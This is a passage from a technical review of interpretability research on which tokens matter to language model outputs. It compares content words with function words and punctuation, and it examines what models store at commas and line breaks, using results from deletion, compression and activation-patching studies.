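joint = log p(remaining reasoning and answer | question)

The answer-only version can leave any fragments that produce the answer, much as input reduction does. The default joint version also requires the model to assign high probability to the remaining reasoning.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested the shortened reasoning by training weaker models on it. They assumed these models would learn well only if the pruning had kept what mattered. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B generated and pruned the reasoning, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B learned from it. On three sets of math and general-knowledge questions, the weaker models did better with greedy pruning than with four other methods of cutting to the same length, including one trained on GPT-4's judgments of importance.

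Pruning kept equations and mathematical symbols and cut pronouns and other back-references early. This pattern weakened under the answer-only version, and the trained models did worse. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the joint score itself, which is a sum over the remaining tokens. Deleting an improbable token also removes its penalty from the sum, so a token can survive because it is easy to predict, even if it has little effect on the answer.

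Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared a ranking computed once on the full reasoning with rankings updated as tokens were deleted. The updated rankings predicted the next deletions better at every stage, and the gap was largest about halfway through. This is the most important finding for word searches because it shows that importance shifts as the context shrinks, which one pass of leave-one-out scores cannot capture. The effect in the "advertisement" example is therefore not limited to 2018 models.

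Estimating the updated scores may take less computation than calculating them exactly. A small network was trained on 200 problems to predict the likelihood after deletion, using only how much attention each token received. On 1,000 new problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual values. All these results come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and from reasoning that reached the right answer. Pruning might select quite different tokens when the reasoning goes wrong.

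### What to report instead of one word

When no word dominates, a researcher can report the smallest set of words that is enough to preserve the answer, or the smallest set whose removal destroys it. These sets can differ. Either place name is enough to preserve the answer "Danube", so destroying it means removing both. The answer "Canberra" depends on both words, and removing either destroys it.

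Alfageeh and colleagues look for a set of words that is enough to preserve the model's output. They use delta debugging, which programmers use to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. It splits the text into pieces and checks whether any one piece alone preserves the output. If none does, it tries leaving out each piece in turn, and if that also fails, it splits the text more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the output. Removing large pieces early can make this much faster than deleting one word at a time.

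The result is not always the smallest possible set. Deleting only "never" or only "fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" probably reverses the sentiment, but deleting both may not, so a procedure that tests only single deletions at the end would keep both words. Several sets may also be equally small, so the search is worth repeating with a different starting split.

Testing pairs is better for studying how words work together. Testing every pair in a long prompt takes many runs, but a shortlist of only the highest-scoring words would leave out the redundant ones. The shortlist should therefore also include words that repeat or imply each other, such as two mentions of a name, or a city and its country. Removing all mentions of one thing together takes only one extra run.

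If many words have small effects, the whole distribution of scores is more informative than the top word alone. Reporting only the top word hides the difference between a top score of 0.06 with ten other words between 0.04 and 0.05, and a top score of 0.80 with no other word above 0.02. Two joint deletions make the distribution much more informative. The researcher first removes the top few words together and compares the fall in confidence with the sum of their separate scores. A larger fall suggests that the words are redundant with each other, and a smaller one suggests that the model needs them together, though the scale used to measure confidence also affects this comparison. The researcher then restores those words and removes all the words that scored near zero. If confidence barely changes, the answer did not depend on them. If it falls sharply, either some of them were redundant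 with each other or the model is reacting to the damaged text, and removing them in smaller groups can help to show which.

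## Do structural words or content words matter more?

Researchers get conflicting results when they sort the most influential words by type. Some find mostly nouns at the top, others find punctuation, and several report that deleting small words such as "the" and "of" lowers a model's scores. The results conflict mostly because the studies draw the line between structural and content words differently, remove different amounts of text and measure different things.

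### Where the line falls

Linguists usually separate content words from function words by whether the class is open to new members. Speakers coin new nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs all the time, but a language rarely gains a new article, preposition, conjunction or auxiliary verb. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) use a list of 116 function words to cover these closed classes in English. Across the 186 languages they surveyed, function words are a small part of the vocabulary but a much larger part of running text.

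Punctuation and template tokens differ from function words, although many studies count or delete all three together. Punctuation shows where phrases and sentences end. Template tokens, such as "Answer:" or the line break before it, mark the format of the prompt and play no grammatical role in the question.

Published lists of function words also differ. Yang and colleagues include "before" and "no" but not "not", "only" or "which". All five are in the list of stop words (very common words that programs often discard) from NLTK, a popular text-processing toolkit. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, count nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words and everything else as function words. This puts numbers in the same class as "the", which is odd for the math problems they study.

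Some words are hard cases under any definition.

| Word | Prompt | Without the word | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | Which of these drugs is not safe? | Which of these drugs is safe? | Reverses it |
| only | Which country borders only South Africa? | Which country borders South Africa? | One right answer (Lesotho) becomes six |
| before | Who was president before Lincoln? | Who was president Lincoln? | Asks about a different president |
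| which | Which river flows through Vienna? | River flows through Vienna? | Almost none |
| please | Please name the river in Vienna. | Name the river in Vienna. | None |
| Vienna (second mention) | I live in Vienna. Which river flows through Vienna? | I live in Vienna. Which river flows through? | Almost none |

Replacing "Which" with "How many" changes the expected answer from a name to a number. "Which" seems unimportant only because the test deletes it instead of replacing it.

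A little evidence suggests that "please" affects models as little as it affects the meaning of a question. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that "please" and "kindly" activate their own features inside a model but do not significantly change the activation or influence of what the paper calls core nodes. In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) deleted phrases such as "could you please" from prompts for GPT-4o mini. The new replies were as similar to the originals as those in a control that only tidied the spacing. However, the deletions shortened the prompts by an average of less than 0.1% beyond the control, so most prompts probably contained no such phrases.

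### Changing one word of an instruction

The best evidence for content words comes from the ZIP experiments, in which Gohari Sadr and colleagues changed one word of an instruction at a time and counted how often the answer changed. They then sorted the significant words by part of speech. Nouns made up 47.4% to 65.9% of these words, depending on the model, and base-form verbs came second in all four models. For GPT-4o mini, the top three words were all content words for every instruction and dataset. "Translation" and "refine" ranked first in the translation prompts, while "think" or "problem" often ranked high on common-sense reasoning.

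Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common nouns are in the prompts. A hand count of the seven instructions gives 72 words, of which 14 are nouns, or 19 if "step-by-step" counts as a noun each of the five times it appears. Nouns are therefore 19% to 26% of the words but roughly half to two-thirds of the significant ones, so their frequency alone doesn't explain their lead.

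Content words may lead partly because ZIP replaces words with related ones. A related noun can change the subject of an instruction, while replacing "the" with "a" rarely does. ZIP also splits text at spaces, so it never scores punctuation marks separately. The seven prompts are all general instructions, such as "Let's think step-by-step", so the result may not apply to the words of a question.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models write before answering. They used two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each reasoning token, they added up the attention it received from all the answer tokens across every layer. They sorted the reasoning tokens into ten equal groups by this total, and the groups that received more attention had a larger share of content words.

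Attention shows which tokens a model draws information from directly, but not what happens when a token is missing. Guo and colleagues also ran a removal test. They kept only the top 30% of the reasoning tokens, attached them to the question and had the model answer. Accuracy was close to that with the full reasoning, and much higher than with tokens chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking.

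The other 70% were therefore mostly dispensable as a group, and function words were especially common at the bottom of the ranking. But the top 30% also contained some function words, so the ranking doesn't show that they were dispensable as a class. The classification may also obscure the importance of mathematical tokens. Guo and colleagues' scheme groups many of them with the function words, but Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that equations and mathematical symbols were pruned last.

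### Punctuation at the end of a prompt

The best single-token evidence for structural words comes from Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. An optimized prompt is a string that a search algorithm adjusts, token by token, until a model continues it much as it would continue an ordinary prompt. The result usually looks like gibberish. Melamed and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, along with a small model they trained on children's stories. They removed each token in turn and calculated its influence:

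influence of token i = average over sampled continuations of [log p(continuation | full prompt) − log p(continuation | prompt without token i)]

The score used here is the leave-one-out score in log-probability, averaged over many continuations instead of calculated for one answer. Among top-ranked tokens, punctuation was the most common type in the base models, and nouns were the most common in the instruction-tuned models. At every lower rank, nouns were the most common in both kinds of model. Melamed and colleagues report that ordinary prompts depend on punctuation and nouns in a similar way.

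In the ordinary prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the final period scored 14.80 with the model trained on stories, while "Tom" scored 7.65 and "played" 2.13. With natural logarithms, 14.80 means removing the period made the continuations about 2.7 million times less probable (on a geometric average), compared with about 2,100 times for "Tom".

The period's position explains most of this. The sampled continuations presumably begin a new sentence, because the prompt ends with a period. Without the period, the next token is more likely to be a period or more of the same sentence, so nearly all the sampled continuations become improbable. "Answer:" came first in the Vienna example for the same reason. Melamed and colleagues also attribute the result to the influence of the final token in models that process text from left to right.

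The finding is therefore good evidence that the last token matters, but weak evidence that punctuation matters elsewhere. Comparing final periods with commas in the middle of a prompt would help separate the effect of position from the effect of punctuation. The difference between base and instruction-tuned models fits this explanation, since a model trained on requests has probably learned to reply whether or not the request ends with a period.

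### Deleting a whole class of words

Other researchers delete every word of one type at once. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. They deleted stop words, punctuation or articles, and in a separate condition had GPT-4o delete only the stop words and punctuation it judged unnecessary to the meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

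| Benchmark and model | Full text | No stop words | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU: Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU: Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
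| BABILong: Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| BABILong: Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong: Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Deleting stop words lowered average accuracy by between 5 and 6 points on both benchmarks. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, this is about a third of the models' margin above chance. Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on MMLU but by 3.9 on BABILong, perhaps because punctuation helps separate the relevant facts from the surrounding text. Deleting articles made little difference on average, and Llama-3-8B did slightly better on BABILong without them.

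Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial tokens play an outsized role. They did not delete an equal number of nouns or verbs for comparison, so their table shows that these tokens matter, but not that they matter more than other words. They describe the stop words only as common function words and mention no exception for words such as "not" and "before", so some of the loss may come from deletions that changed a question's meaning.

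The test with GPT-4o should rule this out, since its selective deletions were supposed to leave the meaning intact. They lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on BABILong. But on BABILong, two of the four models did worse after these deletions than after all stop words and punctuation were deleted. A careful partial deletion should do no more damage than a complete one, so GPT-4o may have made other changes when it copied out thousands of tokens, or the differences may be noise.

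*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) shows how deleting function words can change meaning. Cinderella may look *for* a slipper hidden *in* the castle, or look *at* a slipper hidden *by* the castle. Without stop words, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". Stop words made up about half the words in that study's texts, so deleting them removes far more than a single-word search does. *Brittlebench* (2026) also lists stop-word deletion among the changes most likely to affect a question's meaning or make it unanswerable.

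Deleting one function word throughout a prompt avoids some of these problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, testing GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 short-context and 500 long-context questions. Deleting every "the" had almost no effect, but deleting every "a" lowered performance. Deleting a given word had a larger effect in long contexts than in short ones.

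Zhang and colleagues speculate that models may use tokens such as "a" to hold intermediate results. Models store information about other words at function-word positions. For example, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that in the later layers of two models, the vectors at function words reveal a document's topic almost as well as those at content words. But if storage were the whole explanation, deleting "the" should hurt as well. A simpler possibility is that "a" sometimes carries its own meaning. In a math problem, "three times a week" gives a rate, and "a dozen" gives a number.

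Zhang and colleagues' compression tests also show how much it matters which words are removed. On grade-school math problems, the three models averaged 33.7% accuracy with the full prompt. Removing half of the words at random reduced accuracy to 3.0%. LLMLingua, which uses a small language model to find and remove uninformative tokens, also halved the prompt, but accuracy fell only to 29.7%.

But the uninformative tokens may not be function words. *DiffuMask* (2026) trained a model to prune prompts and compared the types of words before and after, in a small sample from three datasets. The pruned words had nearly the same mix of types as the full prompts, with small differences such as more punctuation and fewer verbs in one dataset. A word's type is only a rough guide to its importance, because a noun that is essential in one sentence can be dispensable in another.

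Chokshi's experiments come closest to comparing the two classes directly. He ran 1,242 prompts through GPT-4o mini with its randomness setting at zero. He compared the replies to the original and altered prompts using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical texts a score of 1.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens saved | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing tidied only | 0.9% | 0.978 |
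| Articles and auxiliary verbs deleted | 12.2% | 0.937 |
| Stop words deleted, except negations and question words | 29.6% | 0.913 |
| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers, negations and question words kept | 35.2% | 0.910 |
| Long content words swapped for shorter synonyms | 0.2% | 0.909 |

Chokshi found that swapping content words for supposed synonyms changed the replies about as much as deleting roughly a third of the prompt. This fits the view that replies depend more on content words than on structural words, but he does not say how many words he swapped, so the effect per word is unknown. Many of the swaps were also poor. Replacing "house" with "family" changes the question, whereas deleting "the" mostly damages the grammar.

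The results for stop words look mild partly because Chokshi did not delete negations and question words, which he expected to matter most. They also varied by task. After stop-word deletion and a few lighter edits, replies to open questions remained very similar to the originals (a similarity score of 0.929), but the score was 0.880 for HellaSwag prompts, which ask for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Chokshi suggests that small words establish exactly what is happening in the scene, which seems plausible. However, he did not measure whether the edits made the replies less accurate.

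### Models trained on altered languages

A model trained only on ordinary English may fail without function words simply because the text is unfamiliar. To address this, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design, from scratch on several versions of Wikipedia. One version kept ordinary English, another deleted all 116 function words, and others changed how the function words behaved.

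They tested each model on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, such as "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" and the same sentence ending in "himself". They altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text, and left out types of pairs in which a function word determined which sentence was grammatical.

| Training text | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 72.7% |
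| Five function words, one for each class | 70.9% |
| Ten invented words for each function word | 69.7% |
| Function words moved next to the word they depend on | 69.7% |
| Function words chosen by the following word | 67.4% |
| Function words shuffled at random | 67.0% |
| No function words | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model without function words lost more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. That model was trained only on text without function words, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the loss. Function words therefore help a model learn and apply grammar. Reducing them to five did little harm, while shuffling them did more, which suggests that they help in large part because they reliably indicate what kind of phrase comes next.

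Yang and colleagues then took the models that had trained with function words and removed those words from the input at test time. They either deleted the words or left them in place and blocked attention to and from them, so each became an empty slot. Deletion lowered accuracy more than blocking did, so they infer that the words' positions are useful even without their identities. Deletion lowered accuracy most for the model trained on ordinary English.

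They interpret this as heavy reliance on function words. But that model was also unfamiliar with text that had words deleted, so the drop reflects both the lost information and the broken English. For comparison, the 60.7% shows how well a model can do on the same sentences when they are familiar.

The test also favors function words because it measures grammar. Choosing between "him" and "himself" depends on the structure of the sentence and hardly at all on whether the person is Rebecca or Susan. A test of factual knowledge could easily reverse the pattern.

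### Why the studies disagree

The seven main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Unit changed or removed | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues | One word of an instruction | Changed answers | Nouns are most of the significant words, or close to it |
| Guo and colleagues | Low-ranked reasoning tokens | Attention, then accuracy | More content words at higher ranks |
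| Melamed and colleagues | One token | Probability of continuations | Punctuation first in base models, nouns in tuned ones |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | All stop words, punctuation or articles | Accuracy | Stop words cost the most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every copy of one word | Task score | "A" matters, "the" barely does |
| Chokshi | A class of words | Similarity of replies | Synonym swaps change replies as much as large deletions |
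| Yang and colleagues | All function words | Grammar test | Removing them hurts learning and use |

Which type of word matters more probably depends mostly on how much text is removed. Suppose a passage has 60 function words and 20 nouns, and that deleting a function word lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.04 on average, while deleting a noun lowers it by 0.10. Each noun then matters two and a half times as much as each function word. But if the effects simply add up, deleting all the function words lowers the log-probability by 2.4, while deleting all the nouns lowers it by only 2.0. Researchers could therefore correctly report either type as mattering more, depending on whether they compare single words or whole categories.

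The effect of deleting several words rarely equals the sum of their individual effects. If function words are partly redundant with each other, deleting all of them will lower the model's confidence more than the single-word scores suggest.

The type of text also matters. A general instruction such as "Let's think step-by-step" has few facts to connect, so the words that name the task tend to matter most. In a long passage, small words and punctuation show which facts belong together. Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Removing half of the words at random slightly raised scores on three of their four groups of long-context tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long passages depend heavily on small words.

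Template tokens such as "Answer:" should be treated separately from other structural words, because their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Kim and Kang found that swapping "Answer:" for "Guess:" mattered much less once the prompt also asked for a short answer. If a search groups template tokens with ordinary structural words, a single format cue could make the whole class look important.

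When researchers change one word of an instruction at a time, the most influential word seems to be a content word more often than content words' share of the text would predict. The evidence for this is limited. It comes mainly from ZIP's tests of seven prompts on four older models, though nouns also rank highest in Melamed and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models. Function words clearly matter as a group, and a single "not" or "only" can decide an answer. But none of these studies shows that structural words matter more than content words, because none compares deleting a structural class with deleting the same number of content words from the same prompts. That experiment would be easy to run, but it would need to leave the last token and the format markers in place.

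## What models store at punctuation and line breaks

When a model processes a prompt, the vector at a comma's position may contain information about the words before it, and later positions can use that vector instead of the words themselves. Deleting the comma can therefore also remove this stored information.

### How a comma comes to hold information

In the first layer, a comma has much the same vector wherever it appears, but attention then adds information from earlier positions. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the vector at the comma can include information about John, parties and dislike. The comma after "John loves parties" ends up with a different vector.

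Training encourages this. A left-to-right model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, which after "the" or a comma is often a content word that is hard to predict without knowing what the text is about. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, report that predicting these content words accounts for most of the prediction error during training. They argue that this forces the model to select the most useful information from the context for the vectors at function words and punctuation. They also found that a small number of such tokens activate most of a model's features, which are recurring patterns in its vectors. That finding is weaker evidence, because a word as common as "the" appears in so many contexts that it would coincide with most features anyway.

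*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* found that a document's topic becomes easier to identify from its function words in the model's later layers. The researchers took 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, averaged the vectors at the determiners, prepositions and pronouns in each one, and trained a simple classifier to identify the specialty from the average. In the early layers, this classifier did far worse than one that used content words, but its accuracy rose steeply from about layer 19. Because the average covers every function word in an abstract, the vector at a single "of" may still hold very little information about the topic.

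Both models in that test read text in both directions. The researchers left out left-to-right models, the kind most people use, because a function word in such a model cannot use information from the noun that follows it. This limits what "the" can store in those models, but it matters less for commas, periods and line breaks, which come after the words they end.

A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to learn whether later positions depend on the information stored at a comma.

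### Deleting a word and hiding it

There are two ways to take a word away from a model, and they cut different things.

| | Text-level removal | Representation-level removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher does | Deletes the word before the model reads the prompt | Lets the model read the word, then blocks attention to its position |
| Vectors at later positions | Contain nothing from the word | May already contain information from the word |
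| What the model loses | Everything the word contributed | Only direct use of the word's position |

The earlier prompt, "Which river flows through Vienna? Answer:", can illustrate this with invented figures. With the full prompt, the model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.92. If the researcher blocks only the final colon from attending to "Vienna", the probability falls only to 0.75, because the positions of the question mark and "Answer" already hold information about the city. If the researcher deletes "Vienna" instead, it falls to 0.12. Direct attention from the colon to "Vienna" accounts for 0.17 of this drop, and the other 0.63 is an estimate of the effect of information that reached the colon through other positions. The estimate is probably too high, because deletion also leaves a broken sentence.

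The effect of hiding a word depends on which positions the researcher blocks. If no later position can attend to "Vienna" in any layer, none can copy its information, and the effect is close to deleting the word and leaving an empty slot. Yang and colleagues hid function words in roughly this way in their grammar test.

### Prompts with worked examples

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of removal to prompts with worked examples. One prompt starts with an instruction to sort news articles by topic. Four examples follow, each with "Article:", the text, a line break, "Answer:" and a label such as "Business". The prompt ends with a new article and "Answer:", and the model has to supply the label. The other tasks were sorting texts by topic in a second task, judging sentiment, sorting questions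 by type, and, in two tasks, judging whether one text follows from another.

They divided the tokens of the examples into three classes:

- Template tokens are "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks.
- Stop words are punctuation marks and common words such as conjunctions, from a short list.
- Content tokens are the rest of the example text, including any function words missing from that list.

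In representation-level removal, the model read the examples normally. Bai and colleagues then blocked the new article and its "Answer:" from attending to one class of tokens in the examples. The instruction and the example labels always stayed visible. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Full prompt | Content hidden | Stop words hidden | Template hidden |
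|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Hiding content tokens barely lowers accuracy, even though they greatly outnumber the other two classes. Hiding the few template tokens lowers accuracy by 23 to 34 points.

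Much of the accuracy lost by hiding the template positions probably comes from the format, since the model can no longer use the positions that show that a label follows "Answer:". On the news task, Llama 2 7B scored 85.0% with the full prompt, 50.2% with no examples and 0.9% with the template positions hidden. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so at 0.9% the model must usually be producing something other than a topic label. The result therefore does not show that the template positions hold most of what the examples teach about the topics. The Vienna search had the same problem, because removing "Answer:" affected whether a river came next more than which river it was.

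The classes also overlap, because Bai and colleagues count the line break as both a stop word and a template token. They hid it whenever they hid either class. One set of results is hard to explain. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on four tasks was identical whether only content positions were visible or stop-word positions were visible too. Yet with only stop-word positions visible, average accuracy was 23.4 points higher than with no examples in the prompt. The test may not cleanly separate the two structural classes.

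The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 4B, the newest model they tested. Over three tasks, the model averaged 81.4% with template positions hidden, 85.6% with content positions hidden, and 18.0% with only content positions visible. Its stop-word and template positions seem largely redundant with each other, like "Vienna" and "Austria" in the river question, so hiding one class has little effect while the other stays visible.

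### Evidence that the content moves

If hiding content positions barely matters, either the models don't use the example articles or the articles' information has already moved elsewhere. To find out which, Bai and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the examples, so that no information from them could reach later positions.

| Model | Full prompt | Content hidden | Content deleted | Extra loss from deletion |
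|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

Deleting the content words lowered scores by 5.5 to 17.9 points more than hiding them did. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models copy information from content words to template and stop-word positions, and use it there. This is the most natural reading, but some of the extra loss may occur because an example with no content words is strange text. A useful control would replace each example article with an unrelated one, which would keep the sentences intact while removing the match between article and label.

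Llama 33B still got 70.4% right with all the content words removed from the examples, compared with 54.6% with no examples, so the labels and the format must have provided much of the examples' benefit.

Deleting the template tokens from both the examples and the new article reduced accuracy to 0% for every model and task. Restoring just the last token of the prompt brought accuracy back to its original level. The model does not give a label without a final cue, so the 0% is almost no evidence about stored information.

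### Meaning, repetition and structure

Bai and colleagues then tested which properties of the template matter by swapping "Article:" and "Answer:" or replacing both with random strings. In a longer version of their paper, "Article:" becomes "dsafjkldaasdfjkl:", for instance. The two random strings were the same for every example in one condition and changed from example to example in another.

| Model | Normal template | Labels swapped | Same random strings | Changing random strings |
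|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |

Replacing the words with random strings lowered accuracy in every model, so the words' meaning matters. The loss had no clear relation to model size. Llama 7B lost 59 points, while the smaller OpenLlama lost 5 and the much larger Llama 33B lost 13. Repetition also matters, because changing the strings from example to example lowered accuracy further in all four models.

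The evidence on structure is weaker. Bai and colleagues used a single example to exclude repetition. Random strings lowered the average from 53.3–76.9% to 10.2–54.0%, and removing the template lowered it to 0%. They interpret the drop to 0% as the loss of structural cues, but removing the template also removes the final cue to answer, which is enough to produce 0% by itself.

All three tests change the text, so they show which templates work well, but not whether a better template works because the model stores more information.

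### Sentiment at commas

An earlier study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), examined the model's internals more directly with activation patching. This method replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. If the output changes to match that other run, the vector carried information that the output depends on.

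Their prompts were short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends "John feels very", and the researchers compared the model's raw scores for "excited" and "nervous". They patched vectors from a story with the opposite feelings into Pythia-2.8B and fixed the attention weights, so the patch could not change which positions the model attended to.

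| Vectors replaced | Change in the difference between the scores |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, such as "John hates parties," | −75% |
| The phrase without its comma | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The two commas mattered about as much as all the words before them. Punctuation mattered more, relative to the phrase before it, as distance increased. When Tigges and colleagues ended each phrase with a period and added irrelevant text after it, the ratio of the period's effect to the phrase's effect rose from 0.29 with no added tokens to 1.15 with 22.

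They found the same pattern in real film reviews. They chose reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a direction in the model's vectors that separates positive from negative words. Removing that direction from every token lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18. Removing random directions had almost no effect. In a cruder test, they replaced each comma's vector with the average comma vector, which lowered accuracy by 19 points.

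This is good evidence that commas carry sentiment in Pythia-2.8B, because the researchers left the text alone and changed only the information the model stored at the commas. But the evidence covers only one kind of information in an old, small model. Commas may be a convenient place to store a summary because they mark the end of a phrase.

### Confidence at a line break

A newer and more detailed example comes from work on stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, a trivia question and its own earlier answer. The answer was followed by a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:".

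The model might work out its confidence at the final colon, after reading the request to rate the answer. Or it might do so by the line break before the request and retrieve the result later. The vector at that line break cannot contain anything from the request, so if that vector controls the rating, the model must have begun evaluating the answer before reading the request.

Kumaran and colleagues ran four tests on the vectors at the line break and the final colon, with the token right after the line break as a control.

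1. Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's own. They subtracted the average vector of 25 low-confidence trials from that of 25 high-confidence trials, and added or subtracted the result. The model had answered correctly in all 50 trials, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.
2. Patching restores a vector after damage. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. They then put back the original vector at one position in one layer.
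3. Averaging, which the paper calls noising, replaces the vector at one position with a mean over 50 high- and 50 low-confidence trials.
4. Swapping transplants a vector from a different question. They compared donors with the opposite confidence against donors with the same confidence, to separate the effect of confidence from the disruption of any transplant.

| Test | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Final colon |
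|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | −1.4% | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Averaging | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupts it after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Moves the rating toward the donor's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Same, but in later layers |

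The effects appear at the line break several layers before they appear at the colon, as expected if the information moves from the line break to the colon. The near-complete recovery at the colon is less informative, because the model computes its output directly from that position.

The recovery figure compares the patched run with the damaged and undamaged ones:

recovery = (patched − damaged) ÷ (undamaged − damaged)

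If the undamaged confidence were 0.95 and the damaged confidence 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it to about 0.27. The vector at the line break in one layer restores some of the rating, but not most of it. Kumaran and colleagues note that the damage continues to spread through every other position, so full recovery would be surprising. But recovery would also be partial if the line break were only one of several places that hold the information.

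Steering and the other tests could also push vectors outside their normal range, which is the off-distribution problem inside the model. At the stronger steering setting, the altered vectors at the line break did fall outside that range, although Kumaran and colleagues report that they stayed within the natural variation. Their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) was 0.992 to 0.994, while the natural range starts at 0.998. But steering moved the vectors at the control position just as far without changing the ratings, so unusual vectors alone cannot explain the result.

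### Tracing the route

These tests locate the information but do not show how it gets there. To find out how, Kumaran and colleagues used attention blocking, which sets the attention from one position to another to zero over a range of layers. They shortened the instructions to a request for a number from 0 to 9, which left fewer tokens between the line break and the final colon.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
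|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as the control | None stood out |
| From the final colon to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Information therefore probably moves from the answer to the line break, and later from the line break to the colon. Hiding the answer from the final colon makes almost no difference, because an earlier position already holds the information used there. Damaging the answer itself, as in the patching test, lowers the rating the most. Hiding a word and deleting it differ in the same way.

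With the original long instructions, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break had no effect. Blocking every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of the ratings, so the information probably passed through the tokens of the instructions. Blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to it. The line break therefore matters a great deal, but other tokens must also carry information from the answer.

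The stored information is also more than a record of the answer's probability. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The layer 40 vector at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and averaging had no effect at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token.

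*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vector at this line break also predicts whether a model will detect its own mistake, even after accounting for the model's stated confidence. The vector predicts which mistakes the model can correct as well, and none of the outward signals tested in the paper could do that.

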